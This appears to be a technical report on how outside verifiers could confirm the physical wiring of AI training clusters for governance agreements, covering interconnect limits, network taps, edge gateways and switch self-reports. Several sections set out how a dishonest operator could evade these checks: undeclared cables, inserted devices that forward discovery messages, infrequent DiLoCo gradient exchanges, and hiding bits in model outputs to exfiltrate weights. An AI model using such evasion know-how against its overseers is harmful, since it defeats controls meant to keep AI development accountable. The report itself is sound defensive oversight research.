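# Verifying the physical network topology of AI training clusters

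## The network of a training cluster and what a check of it must establish

An AI training cluster is a large set of accelerators (chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic of AI training and inference) connected by cables and switches so that they work as one machine. Its physical topology is which device connects to which, through which port and over what cable. Operators check this wiring because a misplaced cable can slow a whole training run. A newer question is whether an outsider who does not trust the operator, such as a regulator or a rival government, could also check it. Several proposals for overseeing AI depend on the answer, including network taps, which record the data on a link, and interconnect limits, which cap the bandwidth between groups of accelerators. Neither has any effect on an undisclosed cable. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms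 for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, worry about selective reporting, because a developer who omits part of a cluster from its report can also omit part of the training.

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from the theory of interactive proofs. The prover operates the cluster, declares its layout and wants the declaration believed. The verifier is an outside party that checks the declaration and trusts neither the prover's hardware nor its software. Proposals vary considerably in how much distrust they assume. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tests a protocol in which the prover installs the verifier's monitoring software and then attests that it covers every link between nodes. In the weakest version, the verifier takes the prover's word. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival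 states, instead assumes that both sides have the best offensive cyber capabilities in the world. A switch's own list of its neighbours might satisfy an auditor in the first setting but would be weak evidence in the second. Even a hostile prover must stay hidden, however, because a single detected attempt to cheat can harm it more than the cheating would have helped.

### Why training needs fast links

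A large model does not fit on one accelerator, and training it on one would take far too long, so operators divide the work. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different batch of data and compute gradients, which are used to correct the model's parameters. The copies must combine their gradients before the next step can begin. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) matches each way of dividing the work to a standard data exchange, called a collective operation. Data parallelism uses AllReduce, which gives every participant the sum of all participants' numbers. Tensor parallelism, which splits single layers of the model into pieces, uses AllGather, which gives every participant all the pieces. Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many sub-networks, use AlltoAll, in which every participant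 sends different data to each of the others.

Training nodes exchange large volumes of data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, as their example. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients total 1.342 terabytes, which a node must both send and receive at every step. If a step lasts ten seconds, that is roughly 260 gigabytes per second. The step time is only an order-of-magnitude guess, but the conclusion that the volumes are large does not depend on its exact value.

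McClure and colleagues give a formula for how long one AllReduce takes on a network of the kind most GPU clusters use:

*t* = log₂(*n*) × (*hα* + *βm* + *γm*)

Here *n* is the number of participants, *h* the number of links on the longest path, *α* the delay per link, *β* the time to send one byte, *γ* the time to add one byte to a running sum, and *m* the size of the message. With the default values (1 microsecond per link, 400 gigabits per second, 1 picosecond per byte, 100 megabytes) and 256 accelerators at most four links apart, there are eight rounds. Each takes 2 milliseconds for sending, 0.1 for adding and 0.004 for link delay, so the total is about 17 milliseconds. With a tenth of the bandwidth, the total rises to about 161 milliseconds. The formula leaves out queues, so real networks take longer.

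Software can hide only some of this time by computing and communicating at once. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that the overlap can slow the overlapped work by more time than it saves. Because every participant waits for the last one, one slow transfer holds up the rest. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, note that at 800 gigabits per second a transfer of a few megabytes to tens of megabytes takes on the order of 100 microseconds, so even a brief delay on one path affects the whole exchange.

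### The parts of the network

A node is one server, typically with eight accelerators. Inside it, links that NVIDIA calls NVLink connect each accelerator to a set of switch chips, so any two accelerators can exchange data at full speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the total bandwidth as 900 gigabytes per second for each H100 accelerator and 1,800 for each B200, compared with 32 to 64 in servers where the accelerators communicate over ordinary PCIe connections. Operators usually keep tensor parallelism inside the node because it needs an exchange of data at every layer.

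In newer designs, the fast links extend beyond a single server chassis. Cisco's reference design for NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 describes a rack in which 18 switch chips connect 72 accelerators spread over many trays. A verifier who wanted to treat the inside of a node as one sealed unit would have to draw the boundary around the whole rack instead.

To reach other nodes, an accelerator uses a network card, commonly one card per accelerator. The card's cable runs to a leaf switch, the first layer of the network between nodes. Leaf switches connect upward to spine switches, which join the leaves to one another. (Google's TPU clusters use a different plan, the torus, in which each accelerator connects directly to its neighbours in a grid whose edges wrap around.)

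In a white paper, Cisco (2025) describes a modest-sized AI cluster in its own data centres, with 32 nodes of eight H100 accelerators each, or 256 accelerators in all. Eight leaf switches and four spine switches connect the nodes, each switch with 64 ports at 400 gigabits per second. Each node has eight cables to the leaves, which makes 256 node-to-leaf links. Each leaf has 32 ports facing the nodes and 32 facing the spines, which makes another 256 leaf-to-spine links, eight between each leaf and each spine. The total of 512 links matches the number of cables in the parts list for this network. NVIDIA also lists a configuration of 32 nodes and 256 accelerators in its reference architecture for the newer B300.

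The cables follow a pattern called rail-optimised wiring. Port 1 of every node goes to leaf 1, port 2 of every node to leaf 2, and so on up to 8. The accelerators that share a leaf form a rail. Two accelerators on the same rail in different nodes are one switch apart. If they are on different rails, they are three switches apart, with traffic going up through one leaf, across a spine and down through another leaf. The data can also cross inside the sending node to the accelerator on the right rail first, and then it needs only one switch. NVIDIA's *Setting the InfiniBand Cluster Topology* gives this shortcut as the reason for the design. Anyone who wants to infer the wiring from how traffic behaves has to know which of these paths the traffic took. They cannot tell from throughput, since in Cisco's tests messages above 64 kilobytes filled the 400-gigabit links completely, both within a rail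 and across rails.

Other clusters vary the pattern.

- *Fewer rails.* The racks of 72 accelerators have four accelerators per tray and hence four rails in Cisco's wiring plan.
- *Less connection between rails.* The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has a separate set of spine switches for each leaf, which saves switches and penalises traffic that has to cross between rails.
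- *Several planes.* NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* shows a design in which each accelerator has two 400-gigabit connections into two parallel networks, so that one broken cable halves the bandwidth without stopping the job. Khashab and colleagues describe a version with four planes.

All of this wiring carries east-west traffic, which stays inside the cluster. North-south traffic, such as users' requests, datasets and finished models, goes to and from the outside world and generally has its own equipment. A tray in the GB300 rack has four network cards for east-west traffic and one for north-south. Cisco's 256-accelerator cluster has one network for users and storage and another for managing the machines. According to the parts list, these two networks need 568 cables and the training network needs 512, so a verifier who counted only the training network's links would miss more than half the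 cables. Many of the 568 are slow management cables, but not all such side networks are slow. In the AMD cluster, the network for data and management gives each node about 200 gigabits per second to storage, half of what one accelerator's port carries in Cisco's design.

### The declared topology as a labelled graph

The declared topology is the prover's list of devices, ports and cables. Mathematically it is a labelled graph, and three sets are enough to write it down:

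- *D*, the devices, each with a type, an identity and a position (and, for a node, the accelerators inside it);
- *P*, the ports, each of which belongs to one device;
- *L*, the links, each of which is a pair of ports with a type, a speed and a length.

In the example, *D* has 44 members (32 nodes, 8 leaves and 4 spines), *P* has 1,024 and *L* has 512. Every port belongs to exactly one link. The real cluster has a graph of the same form, and the check must establish whether the two graphs are equal, including their labels. Comparing only their shapes would miss some errors. For example, if a technician crosses two cables on node 7, so that its third card reaches leaf 4 and its fourth card reaches leaf 3, two links are wrong but the graphs still have the same shape. The length of each cable belongs in the list because it determines how long a signal should take, which any timing test needs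 as a reference.

Operators already write such lists. NVIDIA instructs them to record every connection point to point in a spreadsheet, generate a topology file from it and compare the finished cluster with the plan. The task is easier for an operator than for a verifier because the operator can trust the data from its own switches.

Physical topology differs from logical topology, which is the arrangement that software sets up on the physical network: the routes packets take, the partitions that keep one tenant's machines from reaching another's, and the assignment of parts of a model to accelerators. Logical topology can change in seconds without anyone entering the room or moving a cable, and the change may barely affect performance. When Cisco ran its training network with two different routing schemes, an AllReduce over 64 accelerators reached 390 gigabytes per second with one and 389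 with the other. Tao and colleagues store their models in a form that lets a training run resume under a different parallel layout.

A partition between two groups of nodes is therefore not evidence that they are physically unconnected, because the prover can remove it with a command. Monitoring traffic can also miss links that exist. Cisco reports that its jobs fit within one group of 256 accelerators, so most of their traffic passes through a single leaf and does not reach the spines. Half of the 512 links could be nearly idle for weeks, and a verifier who watched only the traffic would have little evidence that they exist. An experimental workflow in NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cable Validation* instead compares each device's neighbours with the intended cabling, without examining traffic.

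### How the real cluster can differ

Six kinds of mismatch cover the ways in which the real graph can depart from the declared one.

| Mismatch | What is different | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | A declared pair of ports has no connection | One of the eight cables between leaf 3 and spine 1 is absent |
| Wrong endpoint | A cable starts at the declared port and ends at another | Node 7's third card reaches leaf 4 instead of leaf 3 |
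| Substituted device | The wiring is right, but a different device stands at one end | Another switch stands in for leaf 3 |
| Inserted device | Undeclared equipment turns one declared link into two | A small switch sits between node 7 and leaf 3 and passes the traffic on |
| Undeclared link | Two ports have a connection that the list omits | A cable runs from a storage port on node 7 to the next hall |
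| Undeclared accelerator | A chip is present that the list omits | A 33rd node hangs off the small switch |

Undeclared changes to the network tend to come in combinations. An inserted switch helps a dishonest prover only if it has a third port, which leads to an undeclared link and perhaps to undeclared accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues point out that copies of a model in supposedly separate clusters need to exchange only their averaged gradients, so a few compromised devices could bridge the clusters, and one bad link in 512 might be enough.

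Most mismatches will be innocent. Khashab and colleagues report that a non-negligible share of the optical cables in a new cluster malfunctions, sometimes just because dust from the building site got on a connector. The working draft on mutually trusted chips notes more generally that a technical mismatch doesn't reveal its own cause. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, false alarms will make the agreement collapse, but if the prover can pass off every violation as a fault, the check won't deter anyone. The draft proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure for investigating anomalies step by step until they can attribute each one to error or malice.

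### Three hard cases

A graph of devices and cables seems clear enough until one applies it to a real machine room.

The declaration has to include everything the light passes through, including parts without a power supply. A passive splitter, for example, is an optical part without electronics that diverts a share of the light in a fibre. If one is put on the cable between node 7 and leaf 3, the same two ports remain connected at the same speed, and each still reports the other as its neighbour, but a third party may now be reading the link. A declared graph that covered only powered devices would still be correct. If passive parts count, an undeclared splitter is an inserted device, with an undeclared link wherever its third leg goes. The splitter also weakens the light that reaches the far end, which optical measurement could detect. The prover cannot simply promise to use no passive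 parts, because honest clusters contain them. Khashab and colleagues use passive shuffle-boxes, which regroup the fibres of multi-fibre cables so that one network card reaches several planes. One cable may then carry parts of several links, so the declaration has to describe connections fibre by fibre.

Some cables are plugged in but disabled, because operators routinely switch off faulty links to protect the performance of the rest. No data crosses such a cable, so a verifier who watched traffic would conclude that it does not exist, but whoever disabled the port can enable it again. It therefore seems sensible to count a link as existing if a signal could pass between two ports without anyone moving a cable by hand, and to record "disabled" as a label on the link. Under this rule, a prover who omits the cable has left a link undeclared, and a prover who lists it as working has declared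 the link with the wrong label. The rule needs another provision for optical circuit switches, which can join one fibre to another on command; McClure and colleagues mention their use for cutting a large torus into smaller ones. The declaration should list the circuit switch as a device and its fibres as links, treat the current pairing as a setting, and count every pairing the switch permits as possible.

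The last case is a cable that a technician replaced yesterday. Suppose a 20-metre cable failed and only a 30-metre one was in stock. The declaration still lists the right endpoints, but the length is wrong, and so is any expected travel time based on it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that any scheme must allow for swapping units, and that this is hardest for schemes that fix the set of connected chips in advance. The declaration therefore needs a date and a log of changes, and the verifier should compare the cluster at a given hour with the declaration as it stood at that hour. The prover will also want some time to report a repair. If this grace period lasts a day, a dishonest prover can connect something undeclared for most of a day and call it maintenance.

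### Showing that the declared links exist, and that no others do

To show that the declared network graph matches the real one, a check must establish both that every declared link exists and that every existing link is declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI chip use in general, between verifying that declared uses comply with the rules and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. It also separates verifying the uses of known data centres from searching for hidden ones. A topology check applies to a known site and cannot detect a second cluster elsewhere unless a cable connects it to that site.

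The claim of existence consists of 512 smaller claims, one per link, and each can be tested directly by sending a signal into one port and checking whether it comes out at the other. The claim of completeness is that no other links exist, and no list of tests obviously covers it. The 1,024 ports in the example form 523,776 possible pairs, and even that figure leaves out links to equipment that is not on the list. Some verification designs assume completeness. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and assumes that physical monitoring of the building forces all traffic through the recording device.

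In the example, confirming the declared links would also partly rule out undeclared ones. The leaf and spine switches have 64 fast ports each, and the declared links fill all of them. If the verifier could show that each of the 512 links runs directly between its two declared ports, no fast port on any switch would be free for a 513th. Showing that a link is direct is hard, because something could sit in the middle of the cable. The verifier would also still have to check the nodes' other ports and expansion slots, and the storage and management networks. The argument is weaker in a cluster with spare switch ports, because the verifier must also establish that each spare port is empty.

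This also makes the claim of existence more important. A declared link that does not exist gives the prover no computing power by itself, but it leaves free two ports that the declaration lists as in use.

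## Why verification schemes need a complete account of the links

Most proposals for overseeing AI clusters draw a boundary around a group of machines and control the data that crosses it. The links that cross this boundary are known in graph theory as a cut. The group can be a single node, a pod (several nodes joined by fast links and treated as one unit) or a whole building, and the choice determines which links a verifier needs to know about. An undeclared link between two machines in the same group usually does little damage, but data can bypass the control through one that crosses the boundary, while the readings on the declared links look normal.

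### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Kulp and colleagues (2024) proposed the fixed set, a small group of chips with fast connections to each other and no easy way to connect to others. O'Gara and colleagues describe how it might work. Each chip has advance permission to connect only to the other chips in its group, or pod, and data leaves the pod so slowly that combining pods for large-scale training would be difficult. A hardware root of trust, a component whose keys and code the rest of the system relies on, protects the connections against tampering. The chips also test for unauthorised changes, such as new firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find any.

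The adjustable cap limits how many other chips each chip can exchange data with, without using predefined pods. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator or another authorised body can change the limit, and the chips check it periodically and drop connections if it has fallen.

Limiting how many other chips each chip can exchange data with does not by itself limit the size of the cluster. In a ring, every chip exchanges data with only two neighbours, and an AllReduce can run on a ring of any length. Capping the total requires knowing how all the chips connect, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that individual devices lack this information. A server's main processor can list only its own cards, and a switch can list only the devices plugged into it. The operator's management software does have a map of the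 cluster, but it is unclear whether a regulator could require such software and secure it against tampering, especially since clusters combine equipment from suppliers with different tools.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and restricting access to the keys. An undeclared cable between two accelerators would then be useless, because the receiving chip couldn't decrypt the data. NVIDIA's H100 already has encryption hardware for its PCIe connection, though its NVLink ports would probably need the same. The verifier would no longer have to assume that there are no undeclared cables, only that data can't leave a chip by a route that bypasses the encryption.

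One such route goes over PCIe to the server's main processor, which can forward the data to other chips. O'Gara and colleagues expect this route to be slower than a direct connection and suggest adding delay to slow it further. If the prover ran an undeclared cable from that server to another pod, the two pods could exchange gradients even though every accelerator was still directly connected only to its authorised partners.

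### Interconnect limits

An interconnect limit applies to the cables instead of the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very little bandwidth to anything else, enough to carry the tokens of text inference but not training gradients. They think this would require physical access to the hardware and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the prover's code. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found restrictions on bandwidth or latency in five of them.

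It works because copies of a model that serve users, unlike copies in training, do not need to exchange data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-accelerator node serving DeepSeek-R1 produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 megabytes per second for the whole node. Their figure for training is 260 gigabytes per second, roughly 180,000 times as much.

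The limit has to go around pods, which are large groups of nodes. A big model may serve users from many nodes at once, and these exchange a lot of data. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, cites DeepSeek's practice of spreading one serving unit over 4 nodes for reading prompts and 18 for generating text. A limit around each node would stop this legitimate work. To set the limit around pods, the verifier must know which pod each node belongs to and every link between pods, including those in the storage and management networks.

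### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the mechanism on two Azure nodes, each with two A100 accelerators. The accelerators within a node communicated over PCIe at about 32 gigabytes per second, and a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the nodes. A program on each node exported the network counters to a database, which sampled them every 15 seconds. The graphs mostly show five-minute averages of about 20 samples.

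The training runs fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a Mixtral mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters. Both runs split the parameters across all four accelerators, so each step moved parameters as well as gradients between the nodes. In a first comparison, training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second between nodes, roughly 100,000 times the average for inference, which was about 10 kilobytes per second. In the fuller runs, training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. The traffic came in short bursts near the full speed of the link, but sampling every 15 seconds averaged them into a flat line.

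They also checked whether images and video would need more bandwidth than text. Summarising text stayed well below 1 megabyte per second. Generating 1024 × 1024 images, at one request every two seconds, reached about 700 kilobytes per second. Five-second videos needed less because each took so long to compute. They propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second, based on the experiments and "rough visual cues" in the graphs. They also set an alert for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, which is an average of 0.56 megabytes per second. An hour of image generation at the peak rate would therefore trigger the alert while staying under the limit.

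Loading a model onto the accelerators also exceeded the limit. They suggest exempting infrequent bursts, but this could help a cheater, since some training methods communicate only in such bursts. Loading a model does at least send data in only one direction, whereas copies that are training together both send and receive. They also suggest loading models through a server that the verifier trusts, which would be safer.

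One test imitated a cheater by running the Llama training with DiLoCo, a method in which each node trains its own copy for many steps before the nodes average their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the traffic between nodes fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining traffic came in spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second, separated by long silences. The spikes were still far above inference traffic and triggered the alert.

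A cheater who sent the same 100 gigabytes at just under 2 gigabytes per hour might have escaped detection. The transfer would take about 50 hours and trigger neither alert, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this. At that rate, a single exchange of DeepSeek-R1's 1.342 terabytes of gradients would take four weeks, so the mechanism protects much better against training a large model than a small one. They also report runs only with monitoring and alerts, not with an enforced limit. They infer from the measured traffic that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would prevent training from finishing in a reasonable time.

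They call their implementation "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software runs on the prover's machines and the prover can alter its results. They also acknowledge that production systems are much larger and may produce different traffic. Their assumption about gradients fits pre-training that updates all of a model's parameters, but reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of the parameters, needs less communication. They leave both for future work.

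For topology, the program's main weakness is that it monitored only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, although the prover has to attest that it covers every link between nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest secure hardware for a stronger attestation. This could make the figures harder to alter, but a genuine reading from one network card does not show whether the node has another.

### What one undeclared link is worth

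The gradients of DeepSeek-R1 show how much a single missed link can undo. At 1 megabyte per second, moving 1.342 terabytes takes 1,342,000 seconds, or about 15.5 days. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second and moves the same data in 27 seconds. (It can send and receive at once, so the exchange in both directions takes no longer.)

If two pods had to exchange gradients after every ten-second step, even this link would slow them to about a quarter of their normal speed. With DiLoCo, they could exchange every 500 steps, or every 5,000 seconds, and the link would barely slow them. The table gives the result for several routes, assuming full line speed and no computation during the exchange.

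| Route between two pods | Speed | Time for one exchange | Total time compared with free communication, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared links at the proposed limit | 1 megabyte per second | 15.5 days | 269 times as long |
| One unmonitored management cable | 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours | 3.1 times as long |
| One node's connection to an unmonitored storage network | 200 gigabits per second | 54 seconds | 1 per cent longer |
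| One undeclared training-network link | 400 gigabits per second | 27 seconds | 0.5 per cent longer |

These figures are calculated, and the fast links would probably do somewhat worse in practice. A model of this size also might not learn as well with so few exchanges; Sarbakysh and Moskvin's run used a model about 80 times smaller. Still, the 400-gigabit link carries 50,000 times as much as the limit allows, which leaves plenty of room for error. The slow management cable is perhaps more worrying, because a verifier might easily dismiss it as too slow to matter, even though it carries 125 times as much as the limit allows.

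Ten pods connected in a ring would need only ten links. Each link would have to carry about 1.8 times the data, which takes 48 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. The receiving node can then distribute the data over its pod's own fast links, where no limit applies.

The declared links may also need a higher limit than 1 megabyte per second. Cankaya considers a pod with 32 servers and 256 accelerators, the same size as the cluster in Cisco's white paper. Scaling up DeepSeek's published figures gives an output of about 385,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, that is 0.77 megabytes per second, which is within the limit. But services usually wrap each token in identifiers and field names, and at about 250 bytes per token the total is 96 megabytes per second. The prover could add the wrapper outside the pod to stay within the original limit. If the verifier instead raised the limit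 to 96 megabytes per second, one exchange of gradients over the declared links alone would take about four hours.

### Network taps

Baker and colleagues include network taps among six largely independent layers of verification. They suggest that devices vetted by both sides could intercept the data between chips and look for discrepancies with the declared uses. They consider it an open problem how to establish from this data that a cluster ran only the claimed workload.

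In Cankaya's design, the tap computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that other data would practically never match. It sends the verifier only this hash, a timestamp and a signature, while the prover stores the original data. The verifier can later select some of the hashes and require the prover to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

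The first requirement Cankaya lists is "no bypass", which means that all traffic into and out of a node must pass through at least one tap. Because this boundary surrounds every node, the verifier has to know about far more links than it would to check an interconnect limit between pods. If a link is undeclared, every hash from the taps may be correct and every challenge may succeed while a second job runs over that untapped cable.

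Random sampling reduces the amount of traffic to record but cannot make up for a missed link. Cankaya calculates that the links between one pod and the rest of a training cluster could carry 204.8 terabits per second, far too much to store. He rejects tapping only some of the links, because the prover could use the others. Instead, he proposes putting a passive splitter on every link and connecting the splitters to a selector, which passes traffic from one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. The equipment might record only 0.01 per cent of the traffic, but the prover can't predict which part.

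Cankaya and colleagues give the mathematics of such checks. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 0.1 per cent and 3,200 checks, the chance of detection is 96 per cent. This chance does not depend on total traffic, which is why sampling suits very large clusters. But traffic on an undeclared link produces no records. If everything else is honest, *p* is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many records the verifier checks. The verifier would have to find the link another way, such as by inspecting the cables or noticing that the accelerators do less declared work than they should.

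According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Ulyssean (2025) and the engineering company Amodo (2026) have both prototyped physical network taps. Amodo also prototyped a bandwidth limiter for individual server trays. It runs on data processing units, which are network cards with their own programmable processors, so the limit does not depend on software on the server's main processor.

In Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a hashing device sits behind a tap and receives all traffic that crosses the link. The designer has to decide whether to hash entire packets, only their contents, or messages pieced together from several packets. The choice affects whether the prover can later answer a challenge. Cankaya notes that operators rarely keep packet headers for long, and without the headers they cannot reproduce a hash that covered them.

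Prototypes like these can show that a device records or slows the traffic on a given link. Showing that every link has such a device is a separate problem, and progress on it seems slow. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo's own review of the field grades assurance of tap installation as "not on track", along with physical security and audits.

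### A gateway at the edge of the building

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose has the smallest cut, since only the links between the data centre and the outside world cross it. The gateway overwrites the parts of packet headers where the prover could hide a message, using random numbers that prover and verifier generate jointly so that neither can choose them. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message, and it hashes their contents for the verifier. Passive splitters let each side check what the other's devices send, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the design in software at about 39 megabits per second but have not built the hardware.

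Much of the design addresses very small leaks. The prover could hide information in the model's answers through slight variations that the verifier could not distinguish from rounding errors. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a little over two days. The prover could send only about 1 kilobit per day by faking hardware failures at the normal rate.

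An undeclared 400-gigabit fibre through the wall would carry the same model out in 20 seconds, and nothing the gateway does to its own traffic would prevent it. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to monitor the building for such a fibre. They also mention radio, power lines and heat as possible channels, none of which would appear on a list of cables.

### Does a complete boundary make the inside irrelevant?

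If the gateway captured everything, the verifier might hardly need to know the internal wiring. Cankaya argues that perfect capture at the edge would, in theory, make all other taps unnecessary. The prover must send instructions and data to the accelerators and get results back, and all of this crosses the edge if the building has no other connections. Edge taps would also be cheaper, since only a few fibres leave the building, compared with thousands of cables inside. Cankaya estimates that they would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost, while taps on the optical links between accelerators would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

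The argument is strongest for work that produces large results. A model that cannot leave the building is of limited use to a prover who wants to deploy it elsewhere, and even 40 megabits per second might be too slow or too conspicuous to move it out. But Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway prevents only the removal of results and does not directly prevent covert workloads. Some valuable results are also very small. A prover who had secretly tested eight ways of training a model could report the best one in three bits, far fewer than faked failures can carry. The gateway does not restrict covert messages into the building either, so the prover could send new instructions in reply.

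An agreement may also forbid the training itself, whether or not anything leaves the site. A secretly trained model could stay there until the agreement collapsed and inspections ended. A lot of computing can also take place without data crossing even an internal boundary. Cankaya notes that one of Google's TPU pods can contain over 9,000 accelerators, so an entire frontier training run could finish inside a pod without sending traffic through a tap on the links between pods.

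Undeclared internal links can connect accelerators that the verifier does not know about. The verifier might account for every declared chip and still miss a second group that shares the building's storage and power. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend additional taps inside the data centre and checks on how much work the hardware has done. The verifier needs the internal wiring plan to place those taps.

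## What the network reports about itself, and how far device identity helps

The equipment in a cluster already produces a map of its own wiring, because operators need one to find misplaced cables. A verifier could check this map against the declared wiring with almost no extra work. The value of this check depends on the source of each entry and how hard that entry would be to falsify.

### Neighbour announcements on Ethernet

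On Ethernet networks, devices identify themselves to their neighbours through the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). Congdon (2002), in *Link Layer Discovery Protocol and MIB*, set out the design in an early proposal. The message format has changed since then, but the procedure is much the same:

1. Each device regularly sends a short message out of every port. The message contains an identifier for the device, an identifier for the port and a time after which the receiver should discard the information.
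2. The message has a special destination address that standard switches do not forward, so it should get no further than the other end of the cable.
3. The receiving device stores the contents of the message, along with the port on which it arrived.
4. Management software collects these records from all the devices and combines them into a map.

If node 7's third card is mistakenly cabled to leaf 4, leaf 4 receives a message identifying node 7 and that card, and the map shows the miswired link. In each record, the sender supplies its own name and port, and the receiver adds the port where the message arrived. LLDP works in only one direction, so the receiver cannot request information from the sender. Congdon's proposal forbids manufacturers from adding fields that request a reply.

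### The InfiniBand sweep

InfiniBand is the main alternative to Ethernet for connecting nodes. On an InfiniBand network, a program called the subnet manager, which runs on a switch or a server, maps the network by querying each device, starting with the one it runs on. Each device replies with its type, a unique identifier, its number of ports and the port on which the query arrived. If the device is a switch, the manager also queries the state, width and speed of each port. It then sends the same queries out through every active port, with the route written into each packet hop by hop, until it finds no new devices.

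The manager uses the resulting map to assign every device an address and configure how the switches forward traffic. It repeats the sweep when something changes. Each device reports its own information, and the manager infers the links from the routes its queries took.

Operators can save the result as a file with NVIDIA's diagnostic program ibdiagnet. In an example from NVIDIA, one line records that port 2 of a switch connects to port 1 of a particular network card in a particular server, over four lanes of 50 gigabits per second each.

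### Comparing the map with the plan

To find errors, operators also need a statement of what the wiring should be, which can be a set of general rules. Oracle's *Verifying the InfiniBand Network Fabric Network* describes a program that runs six checks on a database rack, such as whether any server connects directly to a spine switch. In one sample output, a single bad cable makes two checks fail, because a server has one connection instead of two and a leaf switch has three servers instead of four. Rules like these would probably miss two swapped cables if the pattern of connections stayed the same.

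NVIDIA's Cable Validation Tool compares the network, link by link, with a list that the operator must supply before the tool can start. In version 1.7.1, each row gives the device and port at each end of a link, and the protocol. Optional columns give the part numbers of the optical modules and the connectors of shuffle cables, which regroup fibres. The list has no column for cable length, so a verifier who wanted to time the links would need a list that includes it.

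A central program called the collector reads the list, and programs called agents run on the switches and on Ethernet servers. Each agent reports its device's ports and neighbours to the collector, which compares them with the list. According to NVIDIA's manual, the agents check the links every 10 seconds, report changes when they find them and otherwise report every 10 minutes. The default settings in the same manual are slower, with data collection every 10 minutes and a full report every 12 hours. For a network of up to 1,000 nodes, the collector needs only a four-core server with 4 gigabytes of memory.

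However, the tool's coverage is uneven. It does not support agents on InfiniBand servers, so it collects data on their links only from the switch end. For the NVLink connections inside a GB200 rack, it takes the expected links from a predefined file for that type of rack.

NVIDIA offers similar checks in other products. Its *Prescriptive Topology Manager* describes software that compares LLDP neighbours with a cabling plan whenever a link goes up or down. NVIDIA's *Cable Validation* describes a workflow that can also work without LLDP by using the switches' forwarding tables, which show the addresses each switch has seen behind each port.

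### Why these checks find mistakes but not deception

All these tools assume that the equipment's reports are accurate. A careless technician can't change what a switch reports, but a dishonest prover can, because it controls the switches, the agents and the collector. The table lists the six kinds of mismatch from the start of this report, what the Cable Validation Tool should show for each, and why it might not.

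| Mismatch | Report if the equipment is honest | Why a dishonest prover might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | Unplugged port, or a link without a signal | The switch's software can list the link as working |
| Wrong endpoint | Wrong neighbour or wrong port | The far end can announce the declared name and port |
| Substituted device | Wrong neighbour | The substitute can use the declared device's name |
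| Inserted device | Unknown neighbour | The device can forward everything and announce nothing |
| Undeclared link | Extra cable | The agent can leave out the port, or the cable can join two devices that have no agents |
| Undeclared accelerator | Extra cable or unknown neighbour | The accelerator can sit behind an inserted device |

The inserted device is the hardest case because no one has to falsify a record. If someone puts an ordinary switch on the cable between node 7 and leaf 3, the switch will not forward LLDP messages and may announce itself, so the tool will detect it. But a device can be made to forward these messages like any other data. Node 7 and leaf 3 then receive each other's genuine announcements, and both correctly report what they received. An InfiniBand sweep has the same weakness because it finds only devices that respond to its queries, which a passive splitter cannot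 do.

The plan can be unreliable too. According to NVIDIA's *Topology Compare Tab*, an operator can choose the network's current state as the master copy for later comparisons. NVIDIA also explains that a newer version of the Cable Validation Tool can generate much of the cable list from existing topology data. This suits an operator who trusts the present wiring and wants to know about changes. But if a verifier accepted such a list as the declaration, the list would include any undeclared link that the network reported at the time and omit any link hidden from that report.

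Cloud customers may get even less detail. NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility* requires AI cloud providers to report which switches lie between each node and the network core, so that customers can place their jobs well. But a "switch" in these reports may be a logical grouping rather than a physical box, and the requirement doesn't cover the management network.

### Experiments with false links

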